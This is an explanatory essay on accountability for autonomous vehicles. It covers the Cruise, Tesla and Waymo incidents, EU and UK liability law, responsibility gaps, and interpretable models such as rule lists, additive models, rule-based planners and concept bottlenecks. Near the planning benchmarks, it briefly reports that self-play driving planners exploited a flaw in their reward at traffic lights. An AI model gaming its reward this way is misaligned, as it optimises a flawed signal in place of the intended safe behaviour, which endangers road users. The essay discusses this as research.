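On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward about six metres with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine how the robotaxi behaved. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline of the robotaxi's errors.

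Before the Nissan hit her, the pedestrian had walked across the robotaxi's lane. A learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the way in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. The forecast was correct, but Koopman points out that under California's rules, drivers should slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The system then predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not use this information because it did not check for collisions between other road users.

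After the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the robotaxi's system intermittently lost track of her. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that braking at that instant would have prevented the collision, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later. Cruise wrote in its own summary that the car "unavoidably struck her", which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding.

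The worst error came after the impact. The collision detector classified a frontal impact as a side impact, partly because the car's own body hid the pedestrian from its lidar at close range. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the system did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the car stopped again only because a wheel was slipping.

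This explanation is fairly detailed, even though the public version of Exponent's report is redacted. Exponent found no failure of hardware or software, so the design itself was inadequate. Investigators might have learned more from a readable prediction model, but they didn't need one to find out why the car had dragged the pedestrian.

Cruise was unwilling to tell the authorities plainly what had happened. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. In meetings with regulators and city officials that day, they planned to play the full video rather than describe what it showed. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also omitted it from its written report to NHTSA and from a later report ten days after the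 crash.

Quinn Emanuel found no evidence so far that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that both Cruise and General Motors were clients of the firm, and that its report covers none of General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later accepted responsibility, however, for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Chapman, 2024). The company was therefore punished chiefly for withholding information, and a readable model in the car would not have changed that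 offence.

### Tesla, 2025: a sealed record

Two drivers died in October 2025 when their Teslas were stationary in motorway lanes and other vehicles hit them from behind. The first crash happened on Interstate 4 in Florida on 6 October, and the second on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, on 31 October. Florida's highway patrol could not say at the time why the first car had stopped, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025).

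The link to driver assistance emerged almost a year later. US carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact, and NHTSA publishes the reports with anything the company claims is confidential blacked out. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash to one of these reports by city, month, car model and time. Tesla had listed the system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, found the same two entries for the Arizona crash. The matches are a news outlet's inference, though the details fit closely.

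In both reports, Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software version, and the field that shows whether the road was within the system's operating domain. Readers cannot tell whether the driver was using Autopilot, the simpler system, or Full Self-Driving. "Engaged" also doesn't mean the system caused the stop. Electrek mentions phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but also the possibility that the driver fell ill and the system held the car in place.

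Secrecy is the obstacle here, at least for the public. Tesla indicated that it held data from the cars' event recorders and remote connection. If those logs show an unconscious driver or a failed sensor, they explain what happened. If they show that an end-to-end network commanded a stop on an empty road, Tesla's engineers may know no more about why than the highway patrol does. Until someone releases the logs, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is only secret or is unknown even to Tesla.

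Neither stop appears to have been officially explained. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November that the same kind of search had found three more deaths. Approval files can also be closed. The Dutch regulator that approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to Popa (2026) in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

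### Waymo: a wrong answer from a person

In Austin, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke Texas law by driving past school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports. By the time Waymo recalled its cars in December for a software update, officials had counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The trade magazine School Bus Fleet quotes the school district as saying that five of these came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place to solve the problem.

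The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of another violation, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

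Investigators have a good record of this event, including video from the bus and the exchange with the agent. To explain the human agent's answer, they would still want to know what the agent saw on the screen, how long the agent had to reply and what training Waymo had given. An unreadable network may still matter in explaining the other violations, or why the car needed to ask. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

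### A recorder for robots

The Tempe investigation depended on data that Uber had stored for its own purposes. Many robots store much less. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, therefore proposed a standard recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Every robot that works among people would carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. After an accident, investigators could use it to find out what the robot had detected and what it had then done. ("Black box" has its aviation meaning here.)

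How much investigators can learn from such a recorder depends on what the machine can store in it. The Tempe log was useful because it held the labels the car gave the woman and the paths it predicted for her. With only video and speed data, investigators would have seen that the car failed to brake, but they would have had to guess whether it had detected her at all. An end-to-end network may have no labels or paths to store, so its log would hold only inputs, outputs and unnamed internal numbers.

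Such a recording would still be useful if it included the exact version of the network. Engineers could then change the recorded inputs and rerun the network to see whether it would have acted differently. After an update, they can do this only if someone has kept the old weights.

A recorder doesn't reduce secrecy unless the rules also specify who may read it. In aviation, an independent investigator takes charge of the recorders after an accident. The Teslas in Florida and Arizona also had event recorders, but the public still doesn't know why the cars stopped.

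### What the law asks for

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes part of this idea a legal duty. It covers excavators, factory robots and similar machines, but not ordinary cars. If a machine's control system has "self-evolving behaviour or logic", a phrase aimed at machine learning, its maker must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions made by its safety software. That data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions in the machine and of new versions of its safety software must remain available for five years. Both records are meant to let authorities check whether the machine meets the rules, and the regulation doesn't give an injured worker a right to see them.

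The EU's AI Act has a broader logging rule, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their makers must also give users enough information to interpret the output. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because they are governed by separate approval laws, which are supposed to take up its requirements later. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, so it does not entitle a pedestrian to learn why a car failed to brake.

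For victims, the revised Product Liability Directive matters more. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The injured person still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. Several new rules make these easier to prove, with separate rules for secrecy and for unreadable models.

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, where this is proportionate, so handing over the model's weights may not be enough.

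Another presumption applies if the claimant has the evidence but still faces excessive difficulty because the product is technically complex. The claimant then need only show that a defect is likely, or that the defect is likely to have caused the damage, for the court to presume it. Under the directive's preamble, the claimant needn't explain how an AI system works to show that it is hard to understand. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

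Suppose a car sold in Germany in 2027 stops on an empty motorway and a lorry hits it. The driver's family could ask a court for the logs, and if the maker withheld them, the court would presume a defect. If the logs showed only that a network had commanded the stop, the family might point to similar stops by other cars of the same model. The maker would then have to prove that the car was not defective, which would be difficult if it could not tell why the network commanded the stop. The family might not need this argument, because the EU's Product Liability Directive also presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction causes damage in ordinary use.

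The maker may have one defence. The directive excuses a company if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence under certain conditions. A maker could argue that nobody could have found the fault among billions of weights, and the family could answer that testing the car on an empty motorway would have revealed it. No court has yet ruled on this argument under the new directive.

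In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate victims when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so victims don't have to wait for anyone to interpret the car's neural network. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself.

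The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or falsify it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. This offence targets conduct like Cruise's omission. Official inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame, much as the NTSB does. The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

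### Is anyone to blame?

A law can make an insurer pay without settling whether anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". On the usual view, people are to blame for what a machine does only if they could have known what it would do and could have controlled it. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do after training, and its user understands it even less. The machine is not a moral agent, so punishing it would make no sense. By this argument, when such a machine kills someone, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

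Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, write mainly about armed forces and list this paper among the origins of the debate. Their own account of opacity suggests a reply. They note that using an unpredictable system is potentially negligent if the user can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to danger. On this view, the person who put the machine on the road is to blame for that decision, because they knew its behaviour was partly unpredictable. Being unable to predict the particular crash doesn't excuse them, just as someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground isn't excused by not knowing which child it would bite.

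The Tempe case supports the reply. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered such encounters. Uber could foresee that someone would cross the road there, even though it could not have predicted the sequence of labels that the system gave the woman.

The reply is weaker when a company has tested carefully and restricted where the machine may drive, but the machine still fails in a way nobody had imagined. Such a failure is bad luck rather than negligence. The law can still require the company to pay, since it chose the machine and profits from it. The preamble to the EU directive takes this position, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Victims can therefore be compensated even when nobody is to blame,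 and Matthias's argument is much more persuasive about blame than about compensation.

"Whoever deploys the machine" can also mean more than one party. A building firm that buys a driverless excavator has no practical way to examine the network inside it, while the manufacturer at least has the training data and test results. It seems fair to hold the firm accountable for using the excavator where the manufacturer said not to, and the manufacturer accountable for how the excavator behaves everywhere else.

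Another danger is that blame will settle on whichever human was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Wood and Rebera concede that a person supervising a system may lack the understanding, time or mental capacity to intervene. The operator in Tempe had plenty of time and was at fault, but Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months before the crash and rarely checked the video of those who remained. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less well the more reliable it is. A company that relies on a human supervisor as its last safeguard has therefore also made a choice whose results it can roughly foresee.

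## Which models can be read directly, and what do they cost in performance?

Rules written by people explained most of the crash in Tempe. Training can also produce readable models if it is limited to simple forms. Engineers call these models interpretable, or *glass-box*. A reader can check different things in each form, and the loss in performance depends mostly on the task.

### Rule lists and decision trees

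A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules. The computer tries them in order and stops at the first one that applies. A made-up list for failure triage might read:

1. If a sensor stopped sending data, answer "hardware".
2. Otherwise, if an object's label changed in the second before the stop, answer "perception".
3. Otherwise, if the car braked for a predicted path that the object did not take, answer "prediction".
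4. Otherwise, answer "motion planning".

Anyone can trace an answer back to one rule and object to it. But the rules apply in order, so rule 3 covers only events in which every sensor worked and no label changed. An event with both a changed label and a wrong prediction therefore counts as "perception".

A *decision tree* asks a question about one feature, and the answer determines the next question. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's answer. A sparse tree has few leaves. To learn a tree or list that is both accurate and short, Rudin proposes looking for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

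share of training examples it gets wrong + *λ* × size

The size is the number of leaves or rules, and *λ* is the penalty for each one. Suppose a tree with 5 leaves gets 12% of the examples wrong and a tree with 20 leaves gets 9% wrong. The small tree has the lower total at *λ* = 0.01 (0.17 against 0.29), but the large one does at *λ* = 0.001 (0.11 against 0.125).

Finding the best tree or list is hard because there are far too many to test one by one. Standard methods instead add whichever question helps most at the moment, and Rudin writes that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS, a program that Rudin's group works on, uses theorems to discard large numbers of lists at once. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. That list has three rules, which predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18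 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, the list is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors.

A random forest, which Uber considered for triage, isn't readable in the same way, because following any one of its trees doesn't explain the combined vote.

### Additive models

An *additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

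*z* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *b* is a base value, and *f*₁ is the curve for the first feature, *x*₁. For a yes-or-no question, *z* is the *log-odds*, which the model converts to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and negative values mean less than that.

A hypothetical triage model estimates the probability that perception caused a failure. In this example, the failure happened in the rain, the map was valid, and the lidar had recorded spurious points, which are reflections from something other than a solid object, such as spray.

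| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Base | −2.0 |
| Spurious sensor points | +1.6 |
| Rain | +0.9 |
| Valid map | −0.3 |
| Total log-odds | 0.2 |

A total of 0.2 gives a probability of 55%. Without the spurious points, the total would be −1.4 and the probability 20%. Unlike a heat map, these contributions don't need to be checked for faithfulness, because they are the calculation itself. The spurious points always add 1.6 to the total, which multiplies the odds by about five, but their effect on the probability depends on the other terms. In dry weather, the points would raise the probability from 9% to 33%, a smaller increase than from 20% to 55%.

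For a continuous feature such as speed, the reader looks at a curve. If the curve for outside temperature had a sharp spike at 0 °C, an engineer might suspect that the thermometer reads zero when it fails, and could correct the data or flatten the curve by hand.

The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine from Microsoft Research. It builds each feature's curve by adding up many very small decision trees that use only that feature. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) adds a margin of error to each curve, so a reader can see where the curve is uncertain. *FlagGAM* (2026) reviews other versions, which use a small neural network for each curve, and builds its own model from rules.

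A plain sum can't make the effect of one feature depend on another. If spurious points were a bad sign in dry weather but normal in rain, the model above couldn't represent that difference. Designers can add a term for a pair of features, which a reader can inspect as a two-way table. But twenty features form 190 pairs, so the model stays readable only if it includes few of them.

### Small trees and small networks that act

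Triage models sort events after the fact. A model that controls a machine chooses an action many times a second, and each action affects what the machine meets next. VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, produces a decision tree for this by imitating a network that already performs well:

1. The network controls the machine while the software records each situation and the network's choice.
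2. The software fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree takes control. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network never got into, and the software asks the network what it would have done there.
4. The software adds these answers to the records, fits a new tree and repeats the process. It finally keeps the tree that performs best.

A small tree can't match the network everywhere, so VIPER concentrates on the situations in which a mistake is expensive. It chooses records for training in proportion to

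value of the best action − value of the worst action

where the network supplies the values. On an empty road, slightly different speeds have nearly the same value, so the weight is small. In front of an occupied crosswalk, the difference between braking and accelerating is enormous.

Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees that played versions of the video game Pong and balanced a pole on a cart. The trees were simple enough to allow formal proofs about their behaviour. The trees for Pong received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the picture on the screen. A tree for driving would likewise need a perception system to supply a list of objects.

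A tree like this is a white box only if it replaces the network. If the network keeps driving and the tree only describes its behavior, the tree is a post-hoc explanation. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and an engineer can't tell whether the explanation for a particular hard stop is one of the wrong ones.

Another approach is to use a very small network to control the car. Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues reported in 2020 that 19 neurons with 253 connections could keep a car in its lane. With so few neurons, an engineer can plot each one's activity against the road and see which respond in a left-hand bend. But the 19 neurons receive 32 unlabelled features learned by a larger image network, so an engineer can find that the car turned because the seventh feature rose without knowing what that feature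 represents.

### Planners written as rules

People can also write a planner themselves. The *Intelligent Driver Model*, a formula for following traffic that dates from 2000, sets a car's acceleration:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v* / *v*₀)^*δ* − (*s** / *s*)²]

In this formula, *a* is the highest acceleration allowed, *v* is the car's speed and *v*₀ is its target speed. The gap to the vehicle ahead is *s*, and *s** is the safety margin. The exponent *δ* determines how early the car eases off as it nears the target speed. Suppose *a* is 1 m/s², *δ* is 4, the target speed is 15 m/s and the safety margin is 15 metres. A reader with a calculator can check that at 10 m/s, the car accelerates at about 0.55 m/s² when the gap is 30 metres and brakes at about 1.45 m/s² when the gap is 10 metres.

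In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) built a full planner called PDM-Closed around this formula. The planner finds the centre line of the lanes along its route and assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It then uses the formula to generate 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each for four seconds, scores them and picks the best. If the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

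The scoring shows most clearly what a reader gains. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, publish the weights of a similar score. Apart from a factor that penalises standing still, it is

score = safety × (7 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 14

Each part lies between 0 and 1, and "safety" is itself a product of scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. Suppose the car is behind a slow van. Overtaking scores 0.6 for time to collision, 1 for progress and 1 for comfort, while staying behind scores 1 for time to collision, 0.4 for progress and 1 for comfort. The total is 0.80 for overtaking and 0.79 for staying behind, so the car overtakes. If a tenth of the points on the overtaking path were off the road, its safety score would fall to 0.9 and its total to 0.72, and the car would stay behind. An engineer can see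 that the decision to overtake was close, and that raising the weight on time to collision from 7 to 8 would reverse it.

Some companies want to write traffic law in this form. Larkin (2026) reports in a trade magazine article, *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, that two companies have demonstrated software that turns legislation into machine-readable rules and continuously checks a car's behaviour against them. The two are a software venture of the supplier FORVIA HELLA and Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies. They present this as deterministic evidence of why a car made every decision.

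That claim overstates what such rules can do. They can show which provisions a planned movement would satisfy or break, but not why a learned planner proposed it. The rules also depend on correct inputs. A rule to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights would not have stopped the Waymo car in Austin once the remote agent had answered that the bus had no active signals. Somebody must also decide what the law means by terms such as a pedestrian who is about to cross.

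### Rudin's argument and the objections

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached, because an explanation is wrong in some cases unless it matches the black box perfectly. An explanation that did match perfectly would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box.

People usually accept black-box models because they expect readable ones to be less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate final models were short and used meaningful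 features.

People also make more mistakes when using complicated models. If a score needs 130 entries and clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin proposes a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* goes further and expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box.

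Rudin's examples may not carry over to cars. They come from criminal justice, medicine, finance and energy, where the data usually arrives as named columns, while a car starts from camera images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them, but maintains that designers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

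Interpretable models also take more work, since experts have to choose the features and the search for a short model can be slow. Rudin argues that a flawed model is worse than the extra work, which is plausible for a product that can kill people. Another objection is that neural networks discover patterns nobody would think to name. Rudin replies that if a pattern matters, an interpretable model might find it too. That is a reasonable hope, but it isn't guaranteed for any particular task.

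Requiring readable models in driving also raises a moral objection. If a black box avoids more crashes than the best readable planner, more people will die if the readable one is used. Rudin's proposed rule allows for this because it applies only where performance is equal. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on measured performance, which differs from task to task.

### The cost on tables

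Recent evidence supports Rudin for tables of meaningful features. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model, with nine other models on a large health survey. With the main set of features, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430. XGBoost and CatBoost, two popular methods that combine many trees, scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, and a neural network scored 0.8432. The researchers decided in advance to treat differences under 0.005 as unimportant. By that standard, the explainable boosting machine was equivalent to eight of the other models and better than the ninth.

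It also took a tenth of a second to make predictions for the 88,413 people in the test set, while TabICL, a large network pretrained for tables, took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor and scored 0.8440.

A triage log is a table of the same kind, with columns such as speed, rain and map validity, so a readable triage model probably loses little accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the survey covers a very large number of people, whereas Tartu's classifiers had only 160 disengagements to learn from. With so few examples, a complicated model is more likely to fit noise in the data than to find subtle patterns. The result also applies only after someone has turned the raw recording into columns, and neither kind of model can use information missing from those columns.

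### The cost in planning

The best-known result for planners comes from nuPlan, a simulator that rebuilds short scenes from 1,300 hours of real driving. A planner drives in each scene for 15 seconds and gets a score from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obeying the rules. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that PDM-Closed scored 92 when the other cars reacted to it and 93 when they followed their recorded paths. The best learned planner they tested scored 72 and 73. Even the plain Intelligent Driver Model scored higher, at 77 and 76.

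A version that combined the rules with a learned part then came first among 25 teams in the nuPlan challenge. The learned part adjusted only the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never acted on, so the rules alone controlled the car. The learned part was included to improve a separate score for predicting what a human driver had done.

Learned planners have since partly caught up. These are later scores for scenes in which other cars react. They come from Le Large and colleagues; Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*; and Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. The hard scenes are ones that PDM-Closed handles badly, and InterPlan adds obstacles and extra traffic.

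| Planner | How it decides | Standard scenes | Hard scenes | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (2023) | rules | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| RAD (2026) | rules | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| FlowDrive (2025) | learned from human driving | 85.4 | – | 37.0 |
| LAD (2026) | learned from human driving | 78.4 | 70.8 | 40 |
| CaRL (2025) | learned by trial and error | 90.6 | – | – |
| GIGAFLOW (2025) | learned by trial and error | 93.8 | – | – |
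| Diffusion Planner with refinement (2025) | learned, plus rules | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
| Mosaic (2026) | learned, plus rules | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

Planners that imitate people still score below rule-based planners here. GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation, scores about a point and a half above the rule-based planners. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) also reports a learned planner with a higher average than PDM-Closed, 85.6 against 84.5 over six groups of scenes. However, the margins it reports imply that its planner scores only about 87 on the standard scenes with reacting traffic. Its lead probably comes from hard scenes with replayed traffic, where PDM-Closed scores only 65.

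RAD shows an advantage of rules that scores alone don't, which is that people can read the code to find what is missing and add it. Ghosh and colleagues could see in PDM-Closed's code that it never changed lanes and that it worked out its possible paths only once, at the start. They let it change lanes and update its paths as it drove. They also added a term that rewards getting closer to the destination, permission to bend minor rules when the road is blocked, and a set of paths from recorded human driving. Performance on the hard scenes rose by more than five points. Much of the weakness that had seemed to require learning came from the planner's inability to change lanes. Ghosh and colleagues still expect rules to fail where drivers have to read social norms or negotiate who goes first.

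*Mosaic* uses a readable score to choose at every step between trajectories from PDM-Closed and a version of FlowDrive, a neural network. The log shows why one trajectory scored higher than the other, but not why the network proposed the one it did. PDM-Closed scored higher in 29% of the steps and the network in 19%. The rest were ties, which went to the network by design, so the black-box network supplied the trajectory about 71% of the time.

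The benchmark favors rule-based planners in some ways. Every planner receives the true positions of all objects and a detailed map. PDM-Closed's scoring also closely resembles the benchmark's, and the simulated cars that react to it follow the same formula it does. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced those cars with learned ones that behave more realistically, the rule-based planners and the combined planner lost points. But the similar scoring can't fully explain the rule-based planners' results, because one of Look's planners uses its own criteria and still reaches 90.4 on the standard scenes and 79.3 on the hard ones.

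Look also tested planners without perfect inputs. It used UniAD, an end-to-end model that keeps intermediate outputs, in a simulator that generates camera images from recordings of real streets. Look left UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only its learned planner, trying sixteen combinations of textbook methods. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven lower. The best one, which searched for a drivable path round the obstacles and then optimised the car's movement along it, raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for the learned planner. It did no better than the learned planner against cars that steered straight at it, because the forecasts it relied on didn't include such a manoeuvre.

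UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenes. Replacing UniAD's planner with a textbook planner was still informative. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault lay in the planning. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause is unclear.

Learned planners can also miss rules that a person would write down. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners much as GIGAFLOW's developers did. Their planners exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

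In simulation, a readable planner scores a couple of points below the best learned planner and above many others. The difference on real roads is less clear. Tesla and Waymo both use learned planners there, where traffic doesn't follow a formula and planners don't receive the true positions of other road users.

### The cost on raw images

No directly readable model comes close to a neural network at finding objects in camera images. A full-HD image has about two million pixels. A decision tree could test whether pixel 41,207 is brighter than 0.4, which is easy to understand but gives almost no information about whether a cyclist is there. If the cyclist moves slightly to the left, the same pixels show different parts of the scene. An additive model does no better. It would need a curve for each pixel, and a sum of separate curves can't express that a dark pixel may be part of a tyre or of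 a shadow depending on its neighbours.

Older programs detected objects using features that people had designed, such as edges and corners. Neural networks replaced them because they were much more accurate, and readability doesn't justify missing more pedestrians. Bellone, Sell and Soe, in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, conclude that a fully readable driving system is probably impractical. They recommend readable models for high-level decisions, such as when to change lanes, and black boxes for perception. Another way to try to narrow the gap between readability and accuracy is to build networks that must base their decisions on named concepts.

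### What a readable model leaves unexplained

Models get harder to read as they grow. A decision tree with up to ten questions on each path can have 1,024 leaves. An engineer can still follow the ten questions behind one hard stop, but can't read the whole tree and be sure that no leaf makes the vehicle accelerate towards a cyclist. For this reason, Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from the University of York, treats transparency as a matter of degree. Code written by people can also become too long to check by reading. The faulty condition in Apollo's prediction module was readable, but it was among more than 29,000 lines.

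A rule is also only as clear as its inputs. If a tree receives embeddings passed between learned components, a rule might be "if number 212 is above 0.7". Such a tree is sparse and exact, but its rules don't explain its decisions because a reader can't tell what number 212 represents.

Even a small model with clear inputs shows only how it calculates its output, not how those inputs affect each other in the world. An engineer might use the additive triage model to estimate how likely a perception fault would have been without the rain. Setting the rain to zero gives log-odds of −0.7, or a probability of 33%. But if the spurious points were reflections from raindrops, dry weather would have removed them too, and the probability would be 9%. The model contains no information about whether rain causes spurious points, so the engineer can't use it to determine which answer is right.

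Retraining can also change its numbers, as it can change the rankings of correlated features. If rain and spurious points nearly always occur together in the log, a new version might give the points 0.9 and the rain 1.6. The original event would still have a probability of 55%, but removing the points would lower it to 33%, compared with 20% in the old version. Both versions are completely readable and fit the log about equally well. Only a counterfactual replay without the points would show what they contributed.

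## Can a driving network be made to act on reasons people can read?

A neural network finds a cyclist in a camera image far better than any readable model can, but the decision that follows can still be readable. Designers can make the network output what it finds under names people chose, and base the final decision only on those outputs. In a looser design, the network writes a sentence of reasoning before it outputs a path. In either design, the named reasons may or may not determine how the vehicle moves.

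### A layer of named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of concepts through which all information must pass before the final decision. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a model has two parts:

*c* = *g*(*x*)

*y* = *h*(*c*)

The first part, *g*, turns the sensor data *x* into a score for each concept, such as "close to cyclist". The second part, *h*, computes the decision *y* only from those scores. People have to label the training examples with the concepts as well as the right decision.

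*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three ways to train the two parts. Developers can train them independently, so that *h* learns from the true concept labels. They can train *g* first and then train *h* on the scores that *g* produces. Or they can train both at once by minimising a weighted sum:

error in the decision + *λ* × error in the concepts

With a small *λ*, training will accept wrong concepts in return for better decisions.

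The second part can be a directly readable model, such as a short tree or a sum of weighted scores. A person can also overwrite a concept's score and recompute the decision. If a car brakes on an empty road with "close to cyclist" at 0.9, an engineer can set the score to 0 and see whether the braking command disappears. This counterfactual replay inside the network needs no simulator because only *h* has to run again.

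### What the names leave out

The main weakness of concept bottlenecks is *leakage*, where a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't describe. In a made-up example, a car should brake hard for a cyclist on a dry road and more gently on a wet one, to avoid skidding. The four scenes below are equally common, and "close to cyclist" is the only concept.

| Scene | True label | Score | Right response |
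|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, dry road | yes | 0.90 | brake hard |
| Cyclist, wet road | yes | 0.95 | brake gently |
| No cyclist, dry road | no | 0.05 | don't brake |
| No cyclist, wet road | no | 0.05 | don't brake |

The concept is perfectly accurate by the usual standard, because every score rounds to the right label. But the second decimal place also encodes the state of the road, and the final part can use that information. An engineer would probably take 0.95 to mean that the network was more confident about the cyclist. If the engineer "corrected" the score to 1.0 to mark the cyclist as certain, the car might brake even more gently.

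*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task with a comparison of two quantities of information:

*I*(score; decision) > *I*(true label; decision)

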